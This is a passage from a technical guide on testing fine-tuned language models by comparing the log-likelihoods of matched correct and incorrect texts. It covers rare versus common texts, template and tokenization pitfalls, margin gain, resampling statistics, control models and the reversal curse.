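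Two regions may also be too few. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) sorted words into five groups at equal steps of log probability, then encoded each word with all 25 possible alphabet shifts. With five groups, a tester can see whether performance falls gradually or drops sharply below a certain probability.

### Typical behaviour and mastery of a rule

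How many unlikely texts the set needs depends on what the tester wants to know. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes whether a model will usually write the correct form of an English verb from whether it gets the form right for every verb, including verbs it would seldom choose. Earlier tests compared pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", using only a few verbs in each sentence frame, and answered neither question properly.

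Their example uses two verbs, "be" and "exist". Say that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented): 0.65 for "are", 0.05 for "is", 0.05 for "exist" and 0.25 for "exists". A test that uses only "be" gives the model a perfect score. Newman and colleagues proposed two other scores:

- The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which the correct form is more probable than the incorrect one. Here it is 0.5, because the model gets "be" right and "exist" wrong.
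- The model-weighted score is the total probability of the correct forms divided by the total probability of all the forms. Here it is 0.7, which is how often the model would write a correct form if it chose among these four.

They collected 3,562 verbs and kept those whose singular and plural forms were both single tokens, which left between 980 and 1,265 verbs depending on the model. They tested GPT2-XL and three models that fill in blanks. Some of the results for GPT2-XL were:

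| Type of sentence | A few chosen verbs | Equally weighted | Model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Verb inside a clause, as after "she said" | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Phrase between subject and verb | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| BLiMP, a second collection of templates | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

Testing a few chosen verbs overstated how well the model had mastered agreement. The model-weighted score isn't directly comparable with the others, since it adds up probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers. But it shows that the model would mostly write correct forms, despite its failures on other verbs.

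Newman and colleagues also grouped verbs by the tested model's own probabilities. For one of the fill-in models and one type of sentence, the equally weighted score was above 94% on verbs in the top 90% of the model's probability and below 80% on verbs in the bottom 0.001%. A verb entered the bottom group only if both of its forms were improbable, so this grouping avoids the circularity described earlier. However, some groups contained very few verbs, and some verbs made little sense in their sentences. GPT2-XL was also at a disadvantage because it predicts the verb from only the words before it. After "The officer", it might reasonably assign probability to "experience" as a noun, as in "The officer experience is overwhelming". All four models were pretrained and had not been fine-tuned for the task.

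Vamvas and Sennrich found that unlikely texts can mislead in the other direction. They tested English–German translation models for two errors that such models almost never make, replacing a specific noun with the vague "Ding" ("thing") and using the genitive case after prepositions that require the dative. For comparison, they also tested for two errors that translation models do make, dropping the negative prefix "un" and leaving out a clause. They trained three large models and three small ones. The small models were distilled, meaning they learned from the large models' translations instead of people's.

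For each error, Vamvas and Sennrich counted how often a model gave the correct German sentence a higher score than the incorrect one. The small models' results were:

| Error | Human-written pairs | Machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a specific noun | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| Genitive for dative | 91.2% | 99.6% |
| Missing "un" | 78.3% | 93.9% |
| Missing clause | 71.3% | 86.3% |

The small models preferred the wrong genitive in 8.8% of human-written pairs and 0.4% of machine-written pairs. For the large models, the figures were 4.6% and 0.1%. The small models' actual translations show that their 8.8% error rate on human-written pairs does not reflect a real weakness.

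Vamvas and Sennrich attribute this to how much each text differed from what the model would have written. To measure the difference, they took the average log-likelihood per token of the model's own translation and subtracted that of the version the model preferred. For the small models on the genitive pairs, the result was 2.7 for human-written texts and 1.1 for machine-written ones. If these are natural logarithms, 2.7 means that tokens in the model's own translation were about 15 times as probable, on a geometric average, as those in the human-written version. The small models had never trained on human translations, which may be why they had more trouble with those texts. Developers who fine-tune a model on another model's answers should expect a similar risk, although this experiment didn't test it.

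Some of the improvement on machine-written pairs may have occurred because Vamvas and Sennrich removed difficult cases when they filtered the translations. The human-written pairs are still a poor guide to what the models write, since the genitive error hardly occurs in the models' translations.

Whether to include texts that a model is unlikely to produce depends on what the test is for. Newman and colleagues add verbs that a model would seldom produce, because testing only a few chosen verbs can make it look better than it is. Vamvas and Sennrich instead replace texts that a model would seldom write, since these can make it look worse.

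The shop should use likely texts to estimate how often customers will receive a wrong delivery date, but it needs both kinds to find out whether the model has learned the two-day rule. The model might succeed on likely texts because it memorised a sentence, or fail on unlikely texts because the wording is strange, so neither kind is enough alone. Vamvas and Sennrich themselves recommend human-written pairs for testing how a model handles improbable contexts, which matters, for example, when a translation system has to use a client's terminology or continue a sentence that a person began.

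### How low a rare correct sentence should score

An unusual sentence ought to have a low probability even if it is correct, but testers rarely know how low. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this by creating an artificial language in which they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They then trained other models on a million of those sentences. For 500,000 new sentences, they subtracted the true log-likelihood from each trained model's estimate.

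The trained models gave most new sentences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, even after 30 million sentences. On sentences from its own training data, however, one model's error fell to almost zero by about the fifth pass, for rare and common sentences alike. A tester who takes reference texts from the fine-tuning data could therefore see excellent scores while the model still underestimates the probability of new texts of the same kind.

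If a model gives correct sentences too little probability, it must give other strings too much. LeBrun and colleagues looked for such strings by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens in each test sentence, with up to 30 changes per sentence. They scored 15 million altered strings and found that the model overestimated the probability of those with enough changes. It also overestimated the probability of entirely random strings of tokens.

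LeBrun and colleagues illustrate the difference between rare and ill-formed text with a sentence about a Montreal pond "filled to the brim with Diet Coke". Probably nobody had written it before, but it is far more plausible English than their ill-formed example, "Certain nak indicate liberationing among theorter codity voters vandalized." Their results suggest that a model will separate two such sentences by less than it should. Suppose the true log-likelihoods are −40 and −70 nats, and the model gives −45 and −62. The model still ranks the sentences correctly, but the margin shrinks from 30 nats to 17. So a smaller margin among unlikely texts doesn't prove fine-tuning failed, and the tester needs to compare it with the starting model's margin.

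LeBrun and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained GPT-2 models on the artificial language. These models also underestimated the probability of new sentences, especially rare ones. But the researchers scored the ill-formed strings only with models trained from scratch, so it is unclear whether fine-tuned models overestimate them too. A random string is also very different from the incorrect text a tester is more likely to use, such as a fluent sentence with a wrong date.

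### Likely and unlikely answers to the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* kept the task the same and varied how likely the correct answer was. Its high-probability set contained 100 news sentences, and its medium-probability set contained versions of those sentences with improbable words. For the low-probability set, it shuffled all the words in each medium-probability sentence except the first and last. On the rot-13 cipher in 2023, GPT-4 scored 51% on the high-probability set and 13% on the low-probability set.

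Shuffled sentences are ungrammatical as well as improbable, so we can't tell from the low set which of the two caused the difficulty. The medium set is a better model for testers who want correct but unusual texts. The effect also appeared outside ciphers. When GPT-4 had to put reversed words back in order, its accuracy was 97% on the high set and 53% on the low set.

A smaller set from the same study is particularly useful for designing pairs. Its coded sentences, when decoded, differed from a likely sentence in one word, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Across the set, both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 produced the likely sentence more often than the correct one. In a likelihood test, "owl" would be the correct text and "own" the incorrect one. This pair is demanding because "own" is much more natural English, so a model that scores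 "owl" higher has almost certainly used the coded message.

Fine-tuning can remove much of the disadvantage of unlikely answers. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025), Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on similar tasks and tested it on answers whose tokens had not appeared in the training answers. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 99.2% on a shift cipher and from 12.8% to 97.5% on forming acronyms. On counting letters, it rose from 11.5% to 37.5%, or to 72.3% when they fine-tuned only one layer of the network. Before fine-tuning, the model counted best when the answer was a common number, such as a multiple of ten. Fine-tuning removed that advantage, and accuracy instead fell as the sequences got longer.

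These gains don't necessarily mean that fine-tuning taught the model the tasks. When Zhang and colleagues merely added an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge, accuracy rose to 49.2% on counting and 46.3% on acronyms, but barely changed on the cipher. They conclude that the model already had much of the information it needed, but its preference for common answers interfered. A tester should therefore give the starting model a good prompt before attributing an improvement on unlikely answers to fine-tuning. The study measured generated answers, so it doesn't show how the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect texts changed.

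### Tests of fine-tuned models

A brief search found no study that scores a fine-tuned text generator on matched correct and incorrect texts from both the likely and unlikely regions. The four-cell design combines methods that researchers developed separately, mostly for models without fine-tuning. Ren and Sutherland did part of this by tracking both right and wrong answers during fine-tuning.

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) uses both samples and fixed texts. It compares 24 fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model on choices between longer and shorter ways of saying the same thing. For the kinds of choice the models were trained on, it reports how often their correct samples used the short version. For two new kinds, it gives each model a long and a short sentence and reports the probability of the short one. A tester could extend the second method to the four-cell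 design by sorting the pairs into likely and unlikely ones under the starting model.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) scores fine-tuned models on reference texts in Nepali written with Latin letters and compares the models' output with those texts. Among three small models, Llama-3.2-3B gave the references the highest likelihood, but its output overlapped with them no more than Qwen2.5-3B's did. The study reports likelihood in bits per byte, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. Dividing the references into likely and unlikely ones might show whether Llama's advantage over Qwen came mainly from texts that neither model would usually write.

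## Scoring the texts and comparing the scores

The tester scores each reference text with both the starting model and the fine-tuned model. A small mistake in joining the prompt and the text can change the scores more than fine-tuning did.

### Building the input

Chat software wraps each message in a chat template, a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tester should use the exact template the developer used for fine-tuning, and the same system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) if there was one. The reference text goes immediately after the marker that opens the model's turn.

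In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a mismatch between the template and the scoring position produced a spread of 56.10 points between set-ups. Three set-ups without this mismatch still differed by 2.00 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. The gap between scoring generated answers and scoring log-likelihoods was 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a tester who has checked a set-up on one model family needs to check it again on another.

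If the starting model had only general training, it may not have been trained on the chat template. Some of the difference between the two models' scores would then reflect how well each handles the template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used plain prompts for this reason, then repeated the comparison with Qwen's chat template. The instruction-tuned models scored higher than the base models in both cases, but for two of them the average margin was much larger with the template. The tester should run both versions and be wary of any conclusion that depends on the prompt format.

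Some reference texts are only the start of an answer. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) began the model's turn with "I tossed a coin and it landed on" and measured the probabilities of heads and tails coming next. The standard template would have closed the turn after this opening, so the researchers removed the closing marker. They also averaged over 50 wordings of the opening and 5 of the instruction, because a single wording can give an unrepresentative result.

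### Choosing which tokens to count

The score should include only the reference text's tokens, not the prompt's. A model's output at each position predicts the next token, so the probability of the first reference token comes from the last position of the prompt. Code that is off by one position will score the wrong tokens but still produce plausible numbers.

If a correct text and a wrong one follow the same prompt, the prompt's tokens add the same amount to both total scores and cancel when the tester subtracts one total from the other. Including them still changes the difference between per-token averages, because each total is divided by more tokens. Suppose two four-token answers score −2 and −6, which average −0.5 and −1.5 per token. If the tester accidentally includes 96 prompt tokens with a total score of −200, the averages become −2.02 and −2.06, and the difference between them shrinks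 from 1.0 to 0.04.

Spaces cause a less obvious problem. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "one" with and without a leading space are different tokens. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), a model gives "one" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end of the prompt cuts this to 5 × 10⁻⁷, a drop of 14.5 nats in log probability, and the model's most probable continuation becomes "ills of the world are seen".

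The same thing happens when a prompt ends in the middle of a word. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) uses the prompt "natural language processin" and the continuation "g". Tokenizing the whole string gives a single token for "processing", which can't appear if the prompt is tokenized separately. In English, ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space avoids this. A simple check is to tokenize the prompt and text together, then separately, and compare the results.

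Even with clean boundaries, a text can usually be cut into tokens in more than one way. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova et al., 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary containing "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can then be tokenized as cab, ca/b, c/ab or c/a/b. The probability that a model writes "cab" is the sum of the probabilities of all four tokenizations, but testers normally score only the one the tokenizer produces.

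Chirkova and colleagues used importance sampling, with 30 tokenizations of each text, to estimate how much this leaves out. With GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM, including alternative tokenizations usually improved the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%. The largest improvements were 1.6% for Twitter posts and 2.0% for transcribed speech, both with GPT-2. In the samples, common words such as "larger" almost always had their standard tokenization, while rare ones such as "temnospondyls" often did not.

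On a text that scores −90 nats, 0.5% is about half a nat and 2% is nearly two nats. Most of this should cancel between two texts that share nearly all their words. It could matter if the correct answer is a long, rare name and the wrong one is a common word. In that case the tester can score several tokenizations of the name and add up their probabilities. Both models in the study are old, so the percentages may differ for newer ones.

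The score should include the token that ends the model's turn only if the reference text is a complete answer. Fine-tuning on short answers can make this end token much more likely whatever the answer is, so it helps to report that token's score separately.

### Running the models

The tester feeds the whole sequence to each model once, with teacher forcing, and saves the log-probability of every token in the reference text and its rank among all tokens in the vocabulary. The log-probability comes from the full distribution, before any temperature or truncation is applied. The tester can calculate totals later, but needs to save the individual values because they can't be recovered from a total.

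Rank matters because a token can become much more probable and still come second. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) studies ten sentences whose correct last word has a close synonym, such as "longing" and "yearning". In some training runs, the loss fell steadily and the correct word became more probable without overtaking its synonym. The models were small, and the paper's ranking depends on how similar the words' internal representations are as well as on their probabilities.

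An easy test of the scoring code is to have the model write an answer with greedy decoding, then score that answer as if it were a reference text. Every token should have rank 1, apart from occasional near-ties. If many tokens don't, the template, the token boundaries or the position is probably wrong. Scoring the same text twice in different batches shows how large the rounding errors are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that log-probabilities are otherwise fixed, whereas samples vary between runs.

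### Sums, averages and answer tokens

The log-likelihood is the right score when both texts have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, it tends to be higher for the shorter text because it is a sum over the tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect for length. Suppose a model gives a one-token word a probability of 0.10. A competing word has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95. The second probability is high because the first token makes the ending almost certain. The summed log-probabilities are −2.30 for the first word and −3.96 for the second, so the model is about five times as likely to write the first word. But the second word's average is −1.98, so it scores higher after the division. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this effect with English verbs whose singular form has two tokens and whose plural has one. After the early stages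 of training, the singular always had the higher average.

Dividing by the number of characters has a similar flaw. If "yes" scores −1.2 and "no" scores −1.0, "no" is more probable, but "yes" has the higher score per character (−0.40 against −0.50). *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, criticises the method for such cases. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), however, dividing by characters often ranked longer answers better than averaging per token did on two of the test sets.

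Another correction subtracts the log-likelihood that the text has after a neutral prompt or no prompt. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) explains that this removes a model's bias towards answers that are likely regardless of the question. It is useful for comparing two answers when one is a more common phrase, such as "New York" and "Ulan Bator".

For tests of fine-tuning, it is best to write pairs with equal token counts and compare their summed token log-likelihoods. Per-token averages are more useful for describing a large collection of texts than for choosing between two answers.

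The tester can also score only the tokens that state the answer. In "The clinic is at 40 Mill Road", the model may give every token a high probability except "40". Fine-tuning on the clinic's letters could raise the sum by several nats because the model has learned the rest of the sentence, while the probability of "40" stays at one in ten thousand. In a minimal pair, the tokens before the difference cancel, but those after it don't, because they follow different words in the two texts. It helps to calculate both the full sum and the score for the answer tokens alone, then look at the individual tokens if the two disagree.

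Scoring the letter of a multiple-choice answer tests something different from scoring the answer's text. *Punching Above Their Weight* fine-tuned very small models to give the label of the right answer. These models did consistently worse when the test ranked the answers themselves by log-likelihood, so they had learned to produce labels more than to recognise right answers. Spaces also matter when scoring letters. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) considered both "A" and "A" with a space in front, since tokenizers and templates differ in which one they make more likely.

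### Margin and margin gain

Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the correct text and y⁻ the matched wrong text. The margin under a model is the difference between their log-likelihoods:

M = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

The margin gain is the change in the margin between the two models:

G = M(fine-tuned) − M(starting)

The gain also equals the rise in the correct text's log-likelihood minus the rise in the wrong text's. Learning the wording of the training data therefore doesn't produce a gain by itself, because it raises the log-likelihood of both texts. Any fixed bias that both models share, such as giving "Wednesday" a higher likelihood than "Thursday", cancels out.

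Comparing the margin (the correct text's total log-probability minus the wrong text's) before and after fine-tuning doesn't fully correct for length. If fine-tuning raises every token's log-probability by 0.1, a correct text of 20 tokens gains 2.0 nats and a wrong text of 15 gains 1.5. The margin grows by 0.5 nats, although the model has learned nothing about which text is right.

### A worked example

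Suppose the shop that delivers after two days tests its model on two orders. One was placed on a Monday, so the correct day is Wednesday and the wrong text gives Thursday. The other was placed on 28 February in a year that isn't a leap year, so the correct date is 2 March and the wrong text gives 1 March. The starting model finds the first correct text fairly likely and the second very unlikely. The log-likelihoods are invented:

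| Region | Model | Correct | Wrong | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Starting | −2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Likely | Fine-tuned | −0.3 | −5.3 | 5.0 |
| Unlikely | Starting | −9.0 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| Unlikely | Fine-tuned | −5.0 | −2.2 | −2.8 |

In the likely region, the margin gain is 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0 nats. Fine-tuning raised the correct text from about three times as probable as the wrong one to about 150 times. In the unlikely region, the gain is −2.8 − (−3.0) = 0.2 nats. The wrong date was 20 times as probable as the correct one before fine-tuning and is still 16 times as probable after it.

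The model learned to answer this customer with a date in early March, but learned almost nothing about which date. The correct text, "2 March", gained 4.0 nats, which makes it about 55 times as probable as before, but the incorrect "1 March" gained 3.8 nats over the same training. A tester who looked only at the correct texts would wrongly conclude that the model had learned most about the end of the month, because "Wednesday" gained only 1.7 nats.

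Samples from this model would also look good, because most orders don't cross the end of a month. For the Monday order, the model now gives the exact correct sentence a probability of 0.74. But for the February order, it gives the correct text a probability of 0.007 and the wrong text 0.11.

One pair in each region can't establish any of this. The model might have trouble with 2 March in particular, or with leap years. The shop would need pairs from orders placed at the end of many different months before concluding that the model hadn't learned to count days into the next month.

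### Other patterns

Other combinations of margins call for different explanations. The figures in this table are invented too:

| Likely margin, before and after | Unlikely margin, before and after | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 5.0 | −3.0, 2.0 | The model learned the rule in both regions. |
| 1.0, 1.1 | −3.0, −2.9 | It didn't learn the rule. If all the texts became more likely, it learned their style. |
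| 6.0, 6.1 | −3.0, 2.0 | It already handled common cases, and fine-tuning extended this to rare ones. |
| 6.0, 6.2 | 4.0, 4.1 | It could already do the task, so the test can't credit fine-tuning. |
| 1.0, 5.0 | 2.0, 0.5 | It learned the common cases but became less reliable on rare ones. |
| 1.0, 5.0 | 2.0, −1.0 | The common answer now overrides exceptions that the model used to get right. |

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies how training changes the starting model's preference for one token over another. The margin can grow (expansion), shrink without changing sign (contraction) or change sign (inversion). The paper applies these terms to pairs in which neither token is the next one in the training example, and always compares the two models after identical preceding text. In one experiment, another training method kept the model's probabilities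 closer to the starting model's than the paper's own method did, by a standard measure of distance, but produced more contractions and inversions. A small overall change therefore doesn't rule out reversals in individual pairs.

The tester should always check the log-likelihoods behind a margin too. If the correct text falls from −2.0 to −4.0 and the wrong one from −3.0 to −9.0, the margin gain is 4.0 nats, the same as in the worked example's likely region. But both texts have become less probable, so the model must have shifted probability to other texts. Those may contain a better wording or a different mistake, and sampling from the model is the quickest way to find out.

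The correct answer can also gain on an alternative and still be very improbable. When Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter model, the gap between the scores of "longing", the correct word, and "yearning" moved 1.38 nats in favour of "longing", but the probability of "longing" still reached only 0.018.

### Finding the token where a text fails

The average loss over a long text can be very low even when the model will get the text wrong. Suppose that 199 tokens of a 200-token answer each have a probability of 0.999 and the remaining one has a probability of 0.02. The average loss is 0.02 nats per token, which is close to perfect. But if another token is more probable than the one with probability 0.02, greedy decoding will always choose that other token instead.

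Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, investigated such positions. LoRA reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training small matrices added to them. The size of these matrices, called the rank, limits how much they can store. Xu and colleagues used LoRA to make two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, memorise texts of up to 10,000 tokens. The texts were ordinary prose, random tokens, or mixtures of the two. Xu and colleagues calculated all losses and accuracies from the answer tokens alone.

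In many settings, the model reproduced almost none of the tokens correctly even though its average loss was close to zero. The researchers traced this to a few positions where the token's probability stayed below 0.5 even when they increased the rank. After a first wrong token, the model was continuing from a text it had never learned, so the errors tended to spread. In tests of Qwen3 on random tokens, position 153 alone accounted for 28% of all failures.

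The threshold is 0.5 because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding will choose it. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a loss of 0.69 nats. Below 0.5, the right token may still be the most likely, for instance if it has a probability of 0.4 and the others have 0.05 each.

Xu and colleagues compared the first position below 0.5 with the first position at which greedy decoding failed. Across 155 cases, the rank correlation was 0.908, where 1 would mean that both ranked the cases identically. Part of this agreement arises because greedy decoding can't fail before the first position below 0.5, but the correlation also suggests that it usually fails soon after that position.

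These positions were learnable. Xu and colleagues changed the training to skip tokens that already scored above 0.5. On random text at rank 128, Qwen3 then reproduced 100% of the tokens, compared with 40% under ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can therefore use token-level scores to find where a model fails and to choose what to train on next.

The study covers only word-for-word memory, two models of similar size and greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, the model would still miss a token with a probability of 0.6 in 40% of cases. A smaller experiment in the same study shows why memorization and rule learning need separate tests. After ordinary fine-tuning at rank 16 on 500 examples of the formula 3x + 5y + 7, Qwen3 answered every tested training example correctly, but only 41% of new ones.

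For shorter reference texts, the tester can subtract the starting model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's at every token. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) does this to detect whether a text was in the training data. At positions where the fine-tuned model's top choice is wrong, it adds up the increases and the decreases separately. Separate sums are useful for other tests too, because a total change of zero could mean that no token changed, or that one gained 3 nats and another lost 3.

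Token-level scores can also show whether the margin between two texts comes from the relevant words. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, tested four open models on pairs of texts that differed only in a few words, such as "the person with a green chair" and "the person who had a green chair". They measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that mattered. These words had more influence than others but rarely accounted for the whole difference, and in two grammar tests they accounted for at most half. Accuracy did not reveal this, since a model could choose the right text nearly every time while much of the difference came from other parts of the text, including the full stops.

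Some difference in later tokens is normal, because changing a word alters what should come next. But if the shop's margin came mainly from the full stop after "Wednesday", the tester would have good reason to doubt that the model had learned about delivery dates.

### Paired comparisons and resampling

Margins usually differ between items by much more than fine-tuning changes them, so the tester should calculate the gain for each item and then average the gains. Suppose the margins of 50 items have a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the gains have a standard deviation of 1 nat. If the tester treats the two models' margins as independent samples, the average difference has a standard error of 1.0 nat. Averaging the gains reduces the standard error to 0.14 nats, so the same data can detect an effect about seven times smaller.

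A paired test then estimates how easily such gains could arise by chance. One version randomly flips the signs of the items' gains thousands of times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This assumes that, if fine-tuning had no effect, a gain of any size would be as likely to be negative as positive.

The bootstrap gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average gain. The tester draws items at random from the test set, putting each back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original, then calculates the new set's average gain. The tester repeats this 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Chirkova and colleagues also used the bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions for their estimates.

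The tester has to draw whole items rather than individual texts. For example, a test might cover 40 facts with five wordings each. If the model has learned a fact, all five wordings will probably show it, so the 200 pairs aren't independent. Suppose the gains have a standard deviation of 2.0 nats between facts and 0.5 nats between wordings of the same fact, and the average gain is 0.4 nats. Treating all the pairs as independent would give a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. Drawing whole facts gives an interval from about −0.2 to 1.0, which includes zero.

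To compare regions, the tester should subtract one region's gain from the other's within each item and apply the same method to the differences. In the shop's example, the difference is 3.8 nats. A statistically significant gain in the likely region and a nonsignificant one in the unlikely region don't show that the gains differ, because they could be nearly the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it.

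An average also doesn't show how the gains are spread across items. A model that gains 2 nats on every item has the same average gain as one that gains 10 nats on one item in five and nothing on the rest, but the second model has learned only a fifth of the material. The share of items whose margin changed from negative to positive is therefore worth reporting too.

Resampling items doesn't account for randomness in training, since another run on the same data in a different order might produce a different model. Wang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with three random seeds, which is few but much better than one.

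### A control model trained on shuffled answers

Fine-tuning can change margins for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as one weekday being more common in the training data. To measure such effects, the tester can fine-tune a second copy of the starting model on the same prompts and answers, but with the answers shuffled so that they no longer match their prompts. This control model is trained for the same number of steps, so its training differs only in how the prompts and answers are paired.

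If the real model's margin gain is 4.0 nats and the control's is 1.5, only about 2.5 nats can be due to that connection. If both gains are 1.5, the tester has no evidence that the model learned the rule.

Shuffling doesn't work well if many answers are the same. With seven weekdays in equal numbers, a random shuffle leaves about one answer in seven correct by chance, so the control model might learn a little of the rule. The tester can prevent this by rejecting any shuffled pair that is correct. But then every example trains the control on a wrong answer, which may push its margins below those of a model that had learned nothing. Testing on prompts that neither model saw in training reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it if the wrong answers follow a pattern. A third model, fine-tuned on unrelated text, would help show how much the shuffled answers had lowered the control's margins.

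### Searching for differences without a hypothesis

All these methods need someone to decide in advance what to test. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead searches a large body of text for the kinds of words that one model predicts better than another.

The method first calculates the probability of every word under both models. It also runs the text through a third model, Longformer, which represents each word in its context as 768 numbers. Adding the two probabilities, which get extra weight, gives 770 numbers per word. The method then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct these numbers using only about 50 of its 3,000 features for each word. Because it uses so few at a time, each feature tends to represent a recognisable kind of word in a particular setting.

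For each feature, the researchers look at up to 50 of the words that activate it most. They keep the feature only if the typical difference between the models is more than 0.1 in probability or 1 nat in log-probability. A language model then suggests a label for each remaining feature and checks it in a second round, and the researchers correct or discard bad labels.

One study compared several pairs of models on about 80 million words of text from sources including books, code and web pages. The chat version of Llama-2-7B predicted the text worse on average than the original, with a perplexity of 13.9 per word against 9.9, but 17 of the 26 features that separated the two favoured the chat version. It was better at predicting exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" after "if you", while the original was better at predicting the layout of archives and parish records. Counting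 features doesn't show which model is better overall, because some cover far more text than others, but it does show that the average hid differences in both directions.

Tjuatja and Neubig also checked whether such differences appear in text that models generate. For two 13-billion-parameter models, they chose eight strings that one model should produce more often than the other and counted them in 500 samples from each. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant. The string "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow", didn't appear in these samples, but in a larger set of 5,000, it appeared 20 times in Llama's text and never in the other model's.

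Like Diff Mining, the method can miss a rule that neither the starting model nor the fine-tuned one has learned. Comparing the fine-tuned model with a stronger model that knows the rule would be more informative. The labels are only suggestions. Since the method picks out the largest differences among thousands of features, some of those differences will be due to chance. The tester should write new reference texts for any interesting feature and score them separately.

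### When the provider does not return scores

A company that offers a model over the internet may not let users score their own texts, in which case the tester's options depend on what the service returns.

If an API gives the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens and lets the tester write the start of the model's answer, the tester can rebuild a text's score one token at a time. For example, the tester can send the prompt with "Your parcel will arrive on" as the start of the answer, request one token, and look for the log-probabilities of "Wednesday" and "Thursday" in the list. This takes one request per token, but for a minimal pair the tester may need only the position where the texts differ.

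A token's absence from the list still puts an upper bound on its log-probability. If "Wednesday" has a log-probability of −0.9, the last of the 20 listed tokens has −7.5, and "Thursday" is not listed, then "Thursday" is at most −7.5 and the margin at that token is at least 6.6 nats. But if the correct token is missing under both models, the tester can't tell whether fine-tuning made it more likely. This will often happen in the low-probability region.

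If the service returns only text, the tester can estimate the margin by sampling answers and counting them. For example, 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones suggest a margin of about log 3, or 1.1 nats. This works only when both answers appear in the samples, and the tester has to decide whether to count one exact wording or every answer with the same meaning. *BehaviorBox* shows how to compare how often chosen strings appear in two models' samples, but its "morrow" example shows that a fairly rare string can require many samples.

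Another option is to show the model both texts and ask which is correct, putting each text first in half of the trials. This tests whether the model can recognise the correct text, which it may do even if it is unlikely to write it.

The developer can also fine-tune an open model on the same data and use it to score the reference texts. This can reveal faults in the data, such as a rule that the examples never make clear. But these scores can't show what the company's own model has learned, because the two models may have started with different knowledge and the company may use a different fine-tuning method.

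## Facts and rules that fine-tuning did not teach

Fine-tuning can teach a model a fact in one wording but not in another. The best-known case is the reversal curse. A model fine-tuned on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can often identify Daphne Barrington but can't name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) tested this by reading the models' answers and by comparing the log-likelihoods of right and wrong names.

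### People described in one order

Berglund and colleagues used invented people, so the facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. In the training sentences, the name always came before the description for 30 people and after it for another 30. A further 30 people appeared in both orders, in separate documents, which gave the models a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 training examples.

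The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 at four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and repeated the training with three random seeds per size, for 12 runs in all. They tested each fact with ten prompts that were absent from training, such as "Who is the director of…?" or a sentence opening like "Hailed as the director of…". Under greedy decoding, the largest model gave these shares of exactly correct answers:

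| Order in training | Tested in the same order | Tested in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

The models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt. Given the original sentence and three worked examples, every model size scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The failure therefore lies in what the models learned from fine-tuning.

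### The correct name against a random one

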